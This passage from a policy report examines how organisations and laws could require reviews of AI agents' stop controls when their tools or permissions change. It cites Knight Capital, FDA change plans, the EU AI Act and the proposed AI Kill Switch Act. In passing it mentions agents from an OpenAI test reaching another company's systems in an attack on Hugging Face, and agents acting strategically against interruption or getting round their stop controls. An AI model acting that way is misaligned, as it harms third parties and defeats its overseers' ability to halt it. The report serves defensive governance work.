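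The regulation's testing rules do not apply to an algorithm that only recommends trades if people place the orders by hand. An algorithm that gains the right to place its own orders loses this exemption, even if it chooses trades the same way. Removing the human step therefore triggers testing, as the section on unattended operation recommends for agents.

Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. This ability, called "kill functionality" in the regulation, does not reverse completed trades. To use it selectively, a firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Firms must separately be able to shut down their trading systems without disrupting the market, and have another way to manage any remaining orders and positions. Firms test these arrangements every year.

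The regulation does not define "substantial", which makes it hard to decide which changes qualify. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for national supervisors. Under the briefing, as summarised in CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms should test after any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. This is so broad that a firm would struggle to exclude many changes. ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. The briefing is not binding (A&O Shearman, *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, 2026).

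### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows what can happen when a firm changes an automated system without checking how it stops. At the time, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

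Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if it ran, but nobody noticed because the function was no longer in use.

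In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight intended new code to replace the Power Peg code and reused a flag (a setting attached to an order) that had formerly activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

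Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

The SEC found several other gaps:

- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
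- No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but nothing blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. Knight ended with positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within a second.
- Knight had no automatic limit for the whole firm, although one of its trading groups did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies.

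The clearest lesson for stop controls comes from the 2005 change, which was made for another purpose but disabled the counter that stopped Power Peg, seven years before anyone needed it. The SEC says that retesting Power Peg at the time could have revealed the problem. In 2012, testing might not have helped, because a reviewer who believed that Power Peg was gone would have had no reason to test how it stopped. The SEC thinks that simply checking that all eight servers had the intended software could have averted the whole event.

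The case also shows that undoing the latest change is not a reliable way to stop a system. The earlier version of SMARS was safe with the earlier orders, but not with orders that carried the reused flag. Similarly, restoring an agent's old settings during an emergency may not be safe if other systems have changed in the meantime.

Power Peg did what its code specified, so the Knight case is not evidence about how AI agents behave. Nor does it show that requiring reviews is enough, because Knight was already subject to a US rule that required risk controls and regular reviews of them. Its staff had concluded that it complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Someone reviewing an AI agent could make the same mistake by testing every listed stop control without checking whether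 any are missing. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The EU regulation now requires a control that might have contained the damage without anyone having to recognise the fault. After an algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on.

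### Medical devices: a range of changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires device makers to submit a change for review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that developers improve often. In 2019 the FDA proposed a different approach for AI software that continues to learn, and in December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve "predetermined change control plans" for devices in general.

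A medical device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its device. If the FDA approves both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that plans for AI-enabled devices have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the maker will control those risks.

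For example, a maker could plan to retrain software that finds tumours in scans and release the new version only if it detects at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed test set, with no more false alarms. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

The exemption therefore depends on an earlier review, in which the regulator examines the limits and the test once. The maker then has to show that each change stays within the limits and passes the test. The EU AI Act also treats changes planned in advance differently from others, as the next section explains.

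### A right to issue refunds

Suppose the furniture shop's customer service agent can read orders and answer customers, and the shop wants to let it issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. Six months later, the shop wants to raise the limit to $60. Adapted to the shop, the rules would treat the two changes differently:

| Rule | New right to issue refunds | Later increase from $50 to $60 |
|---|---|---|
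| Everything except a replacement in kind (chemical plants) | Full review, because the agent's specification did not include refunds | Full review again, if the specification says $50 |
| Eight questions (nuclear plants) | Outside approval, because paying the wrong person is a new type of accident | The shop may proceed with written reasons, if it considers the increase minimal |
| Substantial updates (trading firms) | Testing and authorisation, because the agent can now move money without a person | Probably a short review, since its depth depends on the size of the change |
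| Range approved in advance (medical devices) | Full review, unless an approved plan already includes refunds | No new review if the plan allows up to $100 and the agent passes the agreed tests |

All four rules would normally require a review for the new right, but they differ on the increase, a kind of change that happens often. The chemical plant rule is the easiest to apply, because the shop only has to compare the change with a specification, but it creates the most work. That work may be manageable at a chemical plant because the rule covers only sites with enough of a listed chemical. An organisation could likewise reserve the rule for agents that can do serious harm and use a lighter one for the rest.

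Screening questions require more skill but can catch a small change with a new kind of effect. A materiality threshold needs the least paperwork but gives a product team under pressure the most room to call its own change minor. Approval in advance removes that temptation, but only for changes that someone foresaw and included in the plan.

The trading rules also require a firm to set limits on the value and number of orders before it deploys an algorithm. If the shop followed these rules, it could begin with 20 refunds a day, which would limit the loss to $1,000 a day. It would also need a way to cancel refunds that its bank had not yet paid, with a record of which agent requested each one.

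### Daily changes and new combinations

The main objection to copying these rules is that agents are too different from valves and reactors. A plant may replace a pump once every ten years, while an agent's instructions, tools and files can change every day. Agents are also less predictable, and they can gain an ability from a combination of permissions that are each harmless on their own.

Frequent changes are a problem mostly because reviews take staff time. Suppose an agent changes once every working day, or 250 times a year. If a full review takes two days of work, reviewing every change would take 500 days, or about two full-time employees. If someone screens each change in 15 minutes and sends one in ten to full review, the total falls to about 58 eight-hour days. If a plan approved in advance covers half of the changes that would otherwise need full review, and the 15-minute screening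 is enough to check them against it, the total falls to about 33 days. These figures are invented, but they show why approval in advance is a good reply to this part of the objection. The FDA developed it because reviewing each change separately works poorly for frequently updated software.

It addresses the point about predictability less well. A maker of tumour-detection software can test each new version on the same scans because the software always does the same task, but the furniture shop's agent may receive a request that no test covers. The shop's plan should therefore rely less on test scores and more on limits that other software enforces, such as a daily cap on refunds in the payment system.

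Combinations of permissions are the hardest part. Suppose the shop's plan approves the right to issue refunds and the right to correct customers' bank details. Either may be acceptable alone, but an agent with both could enter a wrong account number and then send money to it. A plan that lets the shop switch ten permissions on or off independently approves 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all.

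The shop can make this manageable by approving a few complete configurations instead of a list of separate permissions. The plan could include one configuration with refunds and another with changes to bank details, but none with both. The shop would have to test the stop in each configuration and check what the agent can reach through other systems. A new combination would need a review even if the shop had already approved every permission in it. This makes the plan somewhat less flexible, but approving permissions separately could give the agent abilities that nobody had considered.

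### Where the analogy fails

The nuclear and medical device rules involve a regulator with no stake in launching the change. A shop that adopts the same questions usually answers them itself, and the team that wants the refund feature has a reason to answer "no". Having someone outside the team decide helps, but an employee of the same company is less independent than a regulator.

These rules also depend on the equipment not working against its operators. Engineers can list the ways a valve may fail, and a valve cannot plan around an attempt to close it. Perez considers the main novelty of agentic AI to be that a capable enough system can act strategically against an interruption. Few agents in ordinary use have shown such behaviour, but the attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to dismiss. An organisation therefore has to ask what an agent could do with a new permission if it kept pursuing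 its task after someone tried to stop it, which isn't among the NRC's eight questions.

These industries also usually have a stop to review. The chemical plant rule requires written shutdown procedures whether or not anything changes, so a reviewer can compare a change with an existing document. Many AI systems may have nothing comparable. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Among agentic systems where a stop was possible but absent, most lacked the technical capacity for one. Two language models classified the incidents, which covered many kinds of AI, so the percentage is not an estimate for business agents. But an organisation that has never tested its stop has no reviewed configuration to compare changes with, so it needs a first review before any rule about changes can work.

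Finally, a chemical plant decides when to replace its own valves, but an agent's owner may not control when its model or tools change. The trading rules deal with this best because they require a firm to retest its connection when an exchange materially changes its systems. The exchange has to tell its members about such a change so that their software keeps working. A supplier that adds a function to an agent's tool may not need to tell the agent's owner for the agent to keep working.

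## What AI laws and official guidance require when an agent changes

The rules in older industries are binding, and each specifies changes that trigger a review. Lawmakers have begun to require stop controls for AI systems too, but laws rarely require a company to review those controls when it gives its agent a new tool.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, for example as a safety component, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, including education, hiring,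 the administration of justice and access to essential services such as credit.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing a system to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not specify how quickly the system must stop or require a drill.

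Three other provisions determine what happens when the system changes:

- Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose.
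- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count.
- Article 25 makes a deployer the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. The same happens if it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

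An unplanned change that breaks the stop required by Article 14 is a substantial modification, even if the agent's purpose stays the same, because the stop is one of the requirements that a substantial modification can affect. This is the closest the Act comes to a trigger for reviewing a stop control.

The rule is somewhat circular, though, because the duty to reassess depends on whether the change affected compliance, and someone has to examine the stop controls to find that out. Providers of high-risk systems must have procedures for managing modifications, which should lead them to check. A deployer has no such duty unless it becomes the provider, which could happen without it noticing.

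### Would a payment tool count?

Whether these provisions apply depends mostly on what the agent is for. If the furniture shop's customer service agent gains a tool for issuing refunds, none of them applies, because customer service is not one of the eight areas and the agent is therefore not high-risk. The Act would not require the shop to check whether anyone can stop the agent, even if the agent could refund any amount.

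Now suppose the shop buys a different agent, which assesses whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Credit assessment of individuals is on the high-risk list. At first the agent only recommends a decision, so halting it only stops the recommendations. The shop then connects a payment tool so the agent can also release the money for each approved loan.

If the provider planned for this tool in its original assessment, adding it is not a substantial modification. The technical documentation must describe planned changes in detail and explain how the system will stay compliant, so the provider should already have considered how the stop control works with payments. This requirement resembles the plans for medical devices in the previous section. A vague statement that the agent "may connect to other services" would probably not be enough.

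If nobody planned for the tool, the shop has to work out whether the stop still brings the agent to a safe state. It probably doesn't if payments already waiting at the bank would go through after a halt. In that case, the shop has made a substantial modification, becomes the provider and needs a new conformity assessment. For credit agents, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body, so the shop would be judging its own change.

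The shop could also get into this position without adding a payment tool. If it gave its ordinary customer service agent access to credit records and let it decide who may pay in instalments, the agent's purpose would change and it would become high-risk. Under the Act, this read-only access therefore matters more than an unlimited refund tool. That priority makes sense for protecting people from unfair credit decisions, but it is a poor guide to which changes weaken stop controls.

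None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU lawmakers have postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, including credit, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Adding a payment tool in 2028 could therefore bring an older credit agent under the Act for the first time.

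Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibilities are clear. Agents strain all three assumptions. In an experiment the paper describes, Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but when the Wall Street Journal hosted it, the agent ordered live fish, gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000.

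The agent's results changed a great deal when its surroundings did, although the losses were trivial and one vending machine is not much evidence. A new location is not obviously a modification of the system. The definition in Article 3(23) handles tool changes better, because it depends on a change's effects rather than its apparent size.

### The EU code of practice

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the language models inside agents, have separate duties under the Act. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". A company that signs up to this chapter writes a report on each such model, including why it considers the risks acceptable.

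The code requires the company to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The code's examples include giving the model access to additional tools and a material change in how the model is used or integrated into other systems. If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

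This comes close to requiring a review when a model gets a new tool, but it applies to the model's developer and to harm on a very large scale. A developer that gave its model general computer use would probably need to update its report. If the furniture shop connected the same model to its bank, the developer might never know, and one shop's payments would not change the model's systemic risk. The review also concerns whether the overall risks are acceptable. It could consider whether people can still stop the model, but it would not test the shop's own stop control.

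### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework for agents deals more directly with deployers. Version 1.5, published in May 2026 and updated that June, lists tool changes as a trigger for its change-management process. It also says that adjusting an agent's autonomy may require a full governance review. Any organisation that follows the framework, whatever its sector, would therefore reassess an agent that gained a refund tool or lost an approval step.

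The same version added system complexity and the use of third-party solutions to the factors organisations should consider when assessing an agent's risk. This is useful for changes that begin outside the organisation. For example, if a supplier takes over part of an agent's work, the assessed risk can change even though the agent does the same job.

The framework is guidance, so an organisation that ignores it breaks no law. Its passage on change management does not mention stop controls, so a team could carry out a full governance review of a new payment tool, covering privacy, accuracy and access rights, and approve it without checking whether anyone can still halt the agent in time. Adding stop controls to the review list would be a small change, and IMDA calls the framework a "living document" that it will keep updating.

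### The US AI Kill Switch Act

No U.S. federal law requires AI systems to have a stop control. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would introduce this requirement for the largest companies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system or something that incorporates one, offers the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The bill would not apply to the furniture shop, however dangerous its agent's permissions were, because the shop would be far below the revenue threshold.

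The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

A company would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. These include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. If the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

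The bill does not require a company to test its shutdown ability, or to review it when a system gains tools or permissions. The department would have to update the definitions and requirements every year, regardless of any changes companies make. But the bill could fairly be read to mean that a company fails to "maintain" its shutdown ability if a new tool destroys it, and the department's rules could add a duty to test.

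The bill weakens this reply because it does not count a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose an update in January breaks the shutdown mechanism and the company discovers this in November. If it repairs the mechanism within 30 days, it has not violated the law, even though for ten months nobody could have shut the system down. The clause also gives companies little reason to test more often, because they have to repair each defect they discover on time.

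The listed abilities also act on the model and its users' accounts. If the furniture shop's agent used a covered model, ending the shop's access would cut the agent off from the model but would not stop the price job due at 2 a.m. The government might also order a stop, and the model's developer would then have to notify users only "to the extent practicable". The bill directs the department to consider a graduated approach that includes moving dependent operations to a backup, but the shop would still need its own fallback.

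### The case for the bill and against it

The bill's sponsors argue that no law currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also cites the Commerce Department's suspension of two Anthropic models in June, for which the department had to rely on export law. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, expects developers who can shut down their agents to release them faster and in higher-stakes markets. The office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown ability, but this does not show what voters think of the bill's thresholds or emergency powers.

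The argument about legal authority is fairly strong. The government never published the June directive and, Perez notes, disclosed no specific national security finding. The bill would at least name who may order a shutdown, require a report to Congress and allow a court appeal.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* presents the opposing case, mostly through Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view. It had been over for a week when OpenAI linked it to its own agents, so an order from Washington would have come too late. A company's own ability to stop its systems would have mattered more, and OpenAI already had some ability to do so.

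Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop there. This is plausible because there is no duty to test, so a company could describe its shutdown mechanism once and never try it. That risk is a reason to add a duty to test, but only a weak reason to have no requirement at all.

He is less convincing on competition. He compares the bill with the approvals that held back commercial drones in the US while China's industry grew, but the bill requires no approval before a company releases a model. His concern about abuse is more serious, because the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that it covers a system pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody is hurt. An order would also stay in force during a request for reconsideration. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen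 and Frazier (2026) similarly object that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who may use them, what they shut off and when their use is justified.

The posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). These dates count against concerns, reported by Reason, that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the attack.

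It is doubtful that the bill would have covered that attack, although its sponsors cite the attack as a problem the bill addresses. A covered incident has to occur outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the attack began during a test that used an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's systems, since the bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as work in a controlled environment. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

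An opinion article in CyberScoop makes a different objection, that mandated controls could introduce new weaknesses. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption that officials could unlock. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper Chip gave the government access, whereas this bill leaves the company in control of the switch. Still, someone who broke into a central switch could halt every service that depends on the model.

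On 26 November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January. If that doesn't happen, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, when Lieu will be in the leadership of a Democratic majority. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes emerging bipartisan support for rules including mandatory kill switches, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

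### Other US bills, state laws and standards

Another bill, the American AI Security Act, does tie a review to changes. Introduced on 10 November, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain powerful models before their first release and again before deployment after "substantial modifications". According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model and could get 30 more. It would examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, so a developer could pass the review even if the model's stop control didn't work.

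The AI INSIGHT Act addresses agents specifically, but only those on the systems of US federal civilian agencies. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that, according to the bill's sponsor, agencies would be able to see which agents they have, restrict each to the access its job needs, monitor what it does and shut it off if necessary. These abilities would give an agency much of what it needs to notice when an agent's access has expanded beyond what its stop controls can handle, but the agency would still need a rule requiring it to compare the agent's access with those controls.

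The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that companies that only use other developers' AI tools would have the lightest requirements. Lighter requirements are understandable, since a small firm can't assess a large model, but these companies usually decide what their agents may do. The bill would therefore require the least from the companies that make most of the changes described in earlier sections.

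The same bill would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to one sponsor's office. California's law requires large developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer that retrained its model could need a new report, but a company would not need one to give an agent built on that model access to its payroll.

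State laws require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could report that an agent kept running after a stop without establishing that a tool added last month was the reason. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may still move faster than Congress, partly because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

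US standards bodies have not filled the gap. The CyberScoop article criticizes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, for not finishing its security standards for agents. The government's general 2023 framework for managing AI risk recommends having a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, but it is voluntary. The October 2026 guidance mentioned in the section on testing is also voluntary. It calls for checking the stop controls before a restart, so a change that weakened them without anyone noticing would not trigger the check.

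### How often a stop is missing

Perez's study of AI incidents, mentioned in the previous section, provides the broadest evidence on how often a stop is missing. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified the incidents under a protocol he fixed in advance. Of some 1,400 incidents, 1,213 remained after exclusions, and nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of those (about 970).

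Where a stop was possible but absent, the study identified whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing. The gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems. This matters for legislation because an official's order to halt an agent achieves little if the company has no means of halting it.

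The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops are missing in general, because incident collections contain cases that became known through the harm they did. An agent that someone halted after one wrong payment will rarely appear in them. Incident reports may also leave out a stop that did happen. Using models from two laboratories guards against the quirks of either one, but both may misread an unclear report in the same way. Any claim that a stop would have been possible is also a judgement about something that never happened.

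The study's results also cannot show how many incidents a review after a permission change would have prevented. A finding that technical capacity was missing does not establish whether it had ever existed, so an agent that never had a working stop would look the same as one whose stop failed after an upgrade.

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may start again. The incomplete restart rules are relevant to changes in a system because developers often modify a system before restarting it. Anthropic, for example, trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated way around its safeguards before it restored full access to the two suspended models.

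### Having a stop and reviewing it

A duty to have a stop and a duty to review changes are separate, and most of these instruments contain at most one of them:

| Instrument | Requires a stop | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance, including the stop, or alters the purpose |
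| EU code of practice, most capable models | Not for a deployer's agent | The developer updates its risk report after material changes, including new tools |
| IMDA's framework | No binding duty | Recommended review of tool changes, with no mention of the stop |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes, for the largest companies | No duty tied to changes |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Not part of the review | Government review of dangerous capabilities after substantial modifications |

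Only the EU AI Act connects changes in an agent's permissions or tool access to a review of its stop controls. The connection applies to a minority of agents and depends on a definition that a deployer could easily misunderstand. An organisation whose agents are not covered has to write the rule itself or get it from a contract or an industry standard.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each place where someone can halt it. This would improve on a rule about the model alone because it could also cover credentials and connected services. Lawmakers would need to define "maintain". They could require the operator to record the configuration in which it last tested the stop, and to test again before expanding the agent's permissions, tools or approvals beyond that configuration. Applying this to every office assistant would be excessive, so the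 duty should depend on what an agent can do, such as moving money or controlling equipment. The AI Kill Switch Act bases coverage on the model's cost and the developer's revenue, which don't measure what an agent can do.

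## A review procedure for changes to an agent

An organisation writing its own rule for reviewing stop controls has no complete procedure to copy, but it can take parts from several sources. The exemption for like-for-like replacements comes from chemical plants, and the practice of writing down why a change needs no review comes from nuclear plants. IMDA recommends lighter or fuller reviews depending on risk, and Zhao and colleagues decide what result would justify a change before they look at the evidence. The screening questions, the boundaries between levels, and the rules on comparison and expiry are new, untested proposals.

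The procedure has seven steps:

1. Record the reviewed configuration.
2. Compare each proposed change with that record.
3. Answer five screening questions.
4. Assign one of three levels of review.
5. Review the change and test the stop.
6. Approve the change with an expiry date, or refuse it.
7. Confirm that the agent in operation matches the approval.

### The record and the comparison

The record should list everything the last test of the stop relied on, including the model, its instructions, each tool and its permissions, the actions that need approval, the rate and spending limits, the operating hours and the credentials. It should also list the people who can order a stop, the systems that depend on the agent, the fallback for each system, and the stop time in the last drill.

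Software can check part of this automatically. As a direction for research, Surapani and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes whenever the underlying data does) of the agent's instructions, model, tools and memory, and tying it to the agent's credentials. Any change would invalidate the credentials until someone authorised the agent again. If the fingerprint included memory, an agent that remembers conversations could lose its valid credentials after each one. Fingerprinting only the instructions, model and tools is more practical, but it would miss changes outside the agent, such as a supervisor leaving.

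Reviewers should compare each proposal with the record, not with the settings just before the change. Suppose the record describes an agent that can make 10 purchases a minute of up to $30 each, with a stop time of 15 minutes. In March its owner raises the rate to 13 a minute. In May someone else raises the maximum to $40, and in July a smaller on-call team lengthens the stop time to 20 minutes. Each change increases the amount at risk before a halt by no more than about a third, but together they raise it from $4,500 to $10,400. If the organisation accepts a loss of at most $10,000, the July staffing change pushes the amount over the limit, although the people who made it were probably not thinking about purchases.

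This comparison fails if every approval resets the record. Only a full review should replace the whole record. A limited check should update only the parts it tested. A change that passes without review should go on a list of differences, which the next reviewer considers together with the new request. The list should also include pending requests, because two teams may each be asking for half of a dangerous combination.

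### Five screening questions

Each question covers one of the five conditions for a working stop:

| Condition | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Could the harm before a halt exceed the agreed maximum, or could the agent do something new that nobody can undo? | Limits in the software, and how long each action stays reversible |
| Notice | Would people see less of a problem, see it later, or take longer to order a stop? | Approvals, alerts, operating hours and requests per supervisor |
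| Reach | Could anything the agent starts or uses keep running after the current stop procedure? | The inventory of jobs, credentials, sub-agents and outside services |
| Independence | Could the agent change or get around any part of its stop control, even through another system? | The agent's effective permissions |
| Safety | Would halting the agent do harm that it would not have done at the last review? | Dependent systems, open transactions and fallbacks |

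The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "don't know". Each "no" needs a short reason that someone else can check, such as "the payment service refuses more than 20 refunds a day" rather than "low risk". "Don't know" counts as "yes", because otherwise the changes that people understand least would get the least review.

### Three levels of review

A change needs no stop review if all five answers are "no". The owner records it with the reasons and goes ahead.

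If only one answer is "yes", a limited check is enough, unless that answer concerns independence. The reviewer examines the affected condition and holds a drill to test it. The drill should normally take place before the change, but it can follow within a week if software can reverse the change at once. A limited check would be suitable when, for example, a supervisor takes on one more agent.

A change needs a full review if two or more answers are "yes" or if the agent could reach its stop control. Some other changes always need one because they give the agent a new way to do harm. The organisation has to finish the review before the change takes effect. The reviewer examines all five conditions, updates the inventory, looks for new paths to the stop control, and holds a drill while the agent is using its new right.

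The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts whole agents into five levels of agency, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick check, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those above may also need technical review and testing. MSD is also building software to enforce its rules while agents run, and it won't allow the highest levels until that software is in place. Classifying agents is simpler than classifying changes, but an agent can gain a dangerous permission without moving up a level.

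The table gives the least review for common changes. A change needs more if the screening answers call for it.

| Change | Condition it threatens | Least review |
|---|---|---|
| New credential with the same rights and expiry time | None | No stop review |
| Removing a right that no person, alert, fallback or stop step uses | None | No stop review |
| Another sub-agent within the reviewed cap and permissions | None | No stop review, but add it to the inventory |
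| Higher limits, with the total at risk still below the threshold | None yet | No stop review, but add it to the list of differences |
| Higher limits that take the total over the threshold | Time | Full review |
| First write access to a live system, or real records in a system the agent can already write to | Time | Full review |
| New right to delete, pay, publish or deploy, or general computer use | Time and reach | Full review |
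| First action on outside people or systems | Time, reach and safety | Full review |
| Removing approval from consequential actions, or giving it to a classifier | Notice | Full review |
| First operation at night, at weekends or on a schedule | Notice | Limited check |
| More agents or requests per supervisor than at the last review | Notice | Limited check |
| Longer-lived or shared credentials, or a service outside central revocation | Reach | Limited check |
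| First right to create keys, schedule work or start sub-agents | Reach | Full review |
| Shared memory or messages with other agents | Reach | Full review |
| Any path to approval settings, alerts, logs, limits or restarts | Independence | Full review |
| New model | Notice and independence | Limited check, or full review if the stop or a relaxed approval relied on the old model's behaviour |
| New system that depends on the agent | Safety | Limited check, or full review if the system cannot wait for its fallback |
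| Loss of a fallback, or of access to logs or alerts | Safety or notice | Limited check |

### Removals that need review

Removing access or data usually makes an agent safer, but it can also take away information that people need to supervise or stop the agent, so not every removal should be exempt from review. For example, a privacy team might stop supervisors from reading customers' messages. This protects customers, but a supervisor who can see a refund and not the complaint behind it can no longer tell whether the refund is justified. If the organisation starts deleting logs after seven days instead of 90, an administrator may be unable to find a job that the agent scheduled last month.

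Removing an agent's access sometimes causes harm directly. An agent that can no longer see the refund history cannot tell that it has already paid a customer, so it may pay again.

Fallbacks can also weaken gradually. IMDA warns that once agents take over a process, employees may forget how to do it by hand. An organisation can detect this by having employees do the work without the agent for an hour or two every few months.

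Before removing anything, a reviewer should find out whether any person, alert, fallback or stop step uses it. If nobody knows, the reviewer can remove it from a test copy and run a drill there, which will probably reveal any problem.

### Who decides

The person who requests a change should not also approve it. Software can enforce this by rejecting an approval from the requester's account. The requester explains the purpose of the change and drafts the screening answers. The approver should come from another team and be accountable for the loss if the stop fails. Whoever would have to order a stop overnight should also be able to block the change, because they know best whether they could act in time.

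PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, divides responsibility in a similar way for agents that draft internal reports, according to IMDA. One person confirms that the business needs the application and remains accountable for its use. A technology risk team advises on controls, while the developers watch for changes to the underlying model and handle them through the firm's usual change process.

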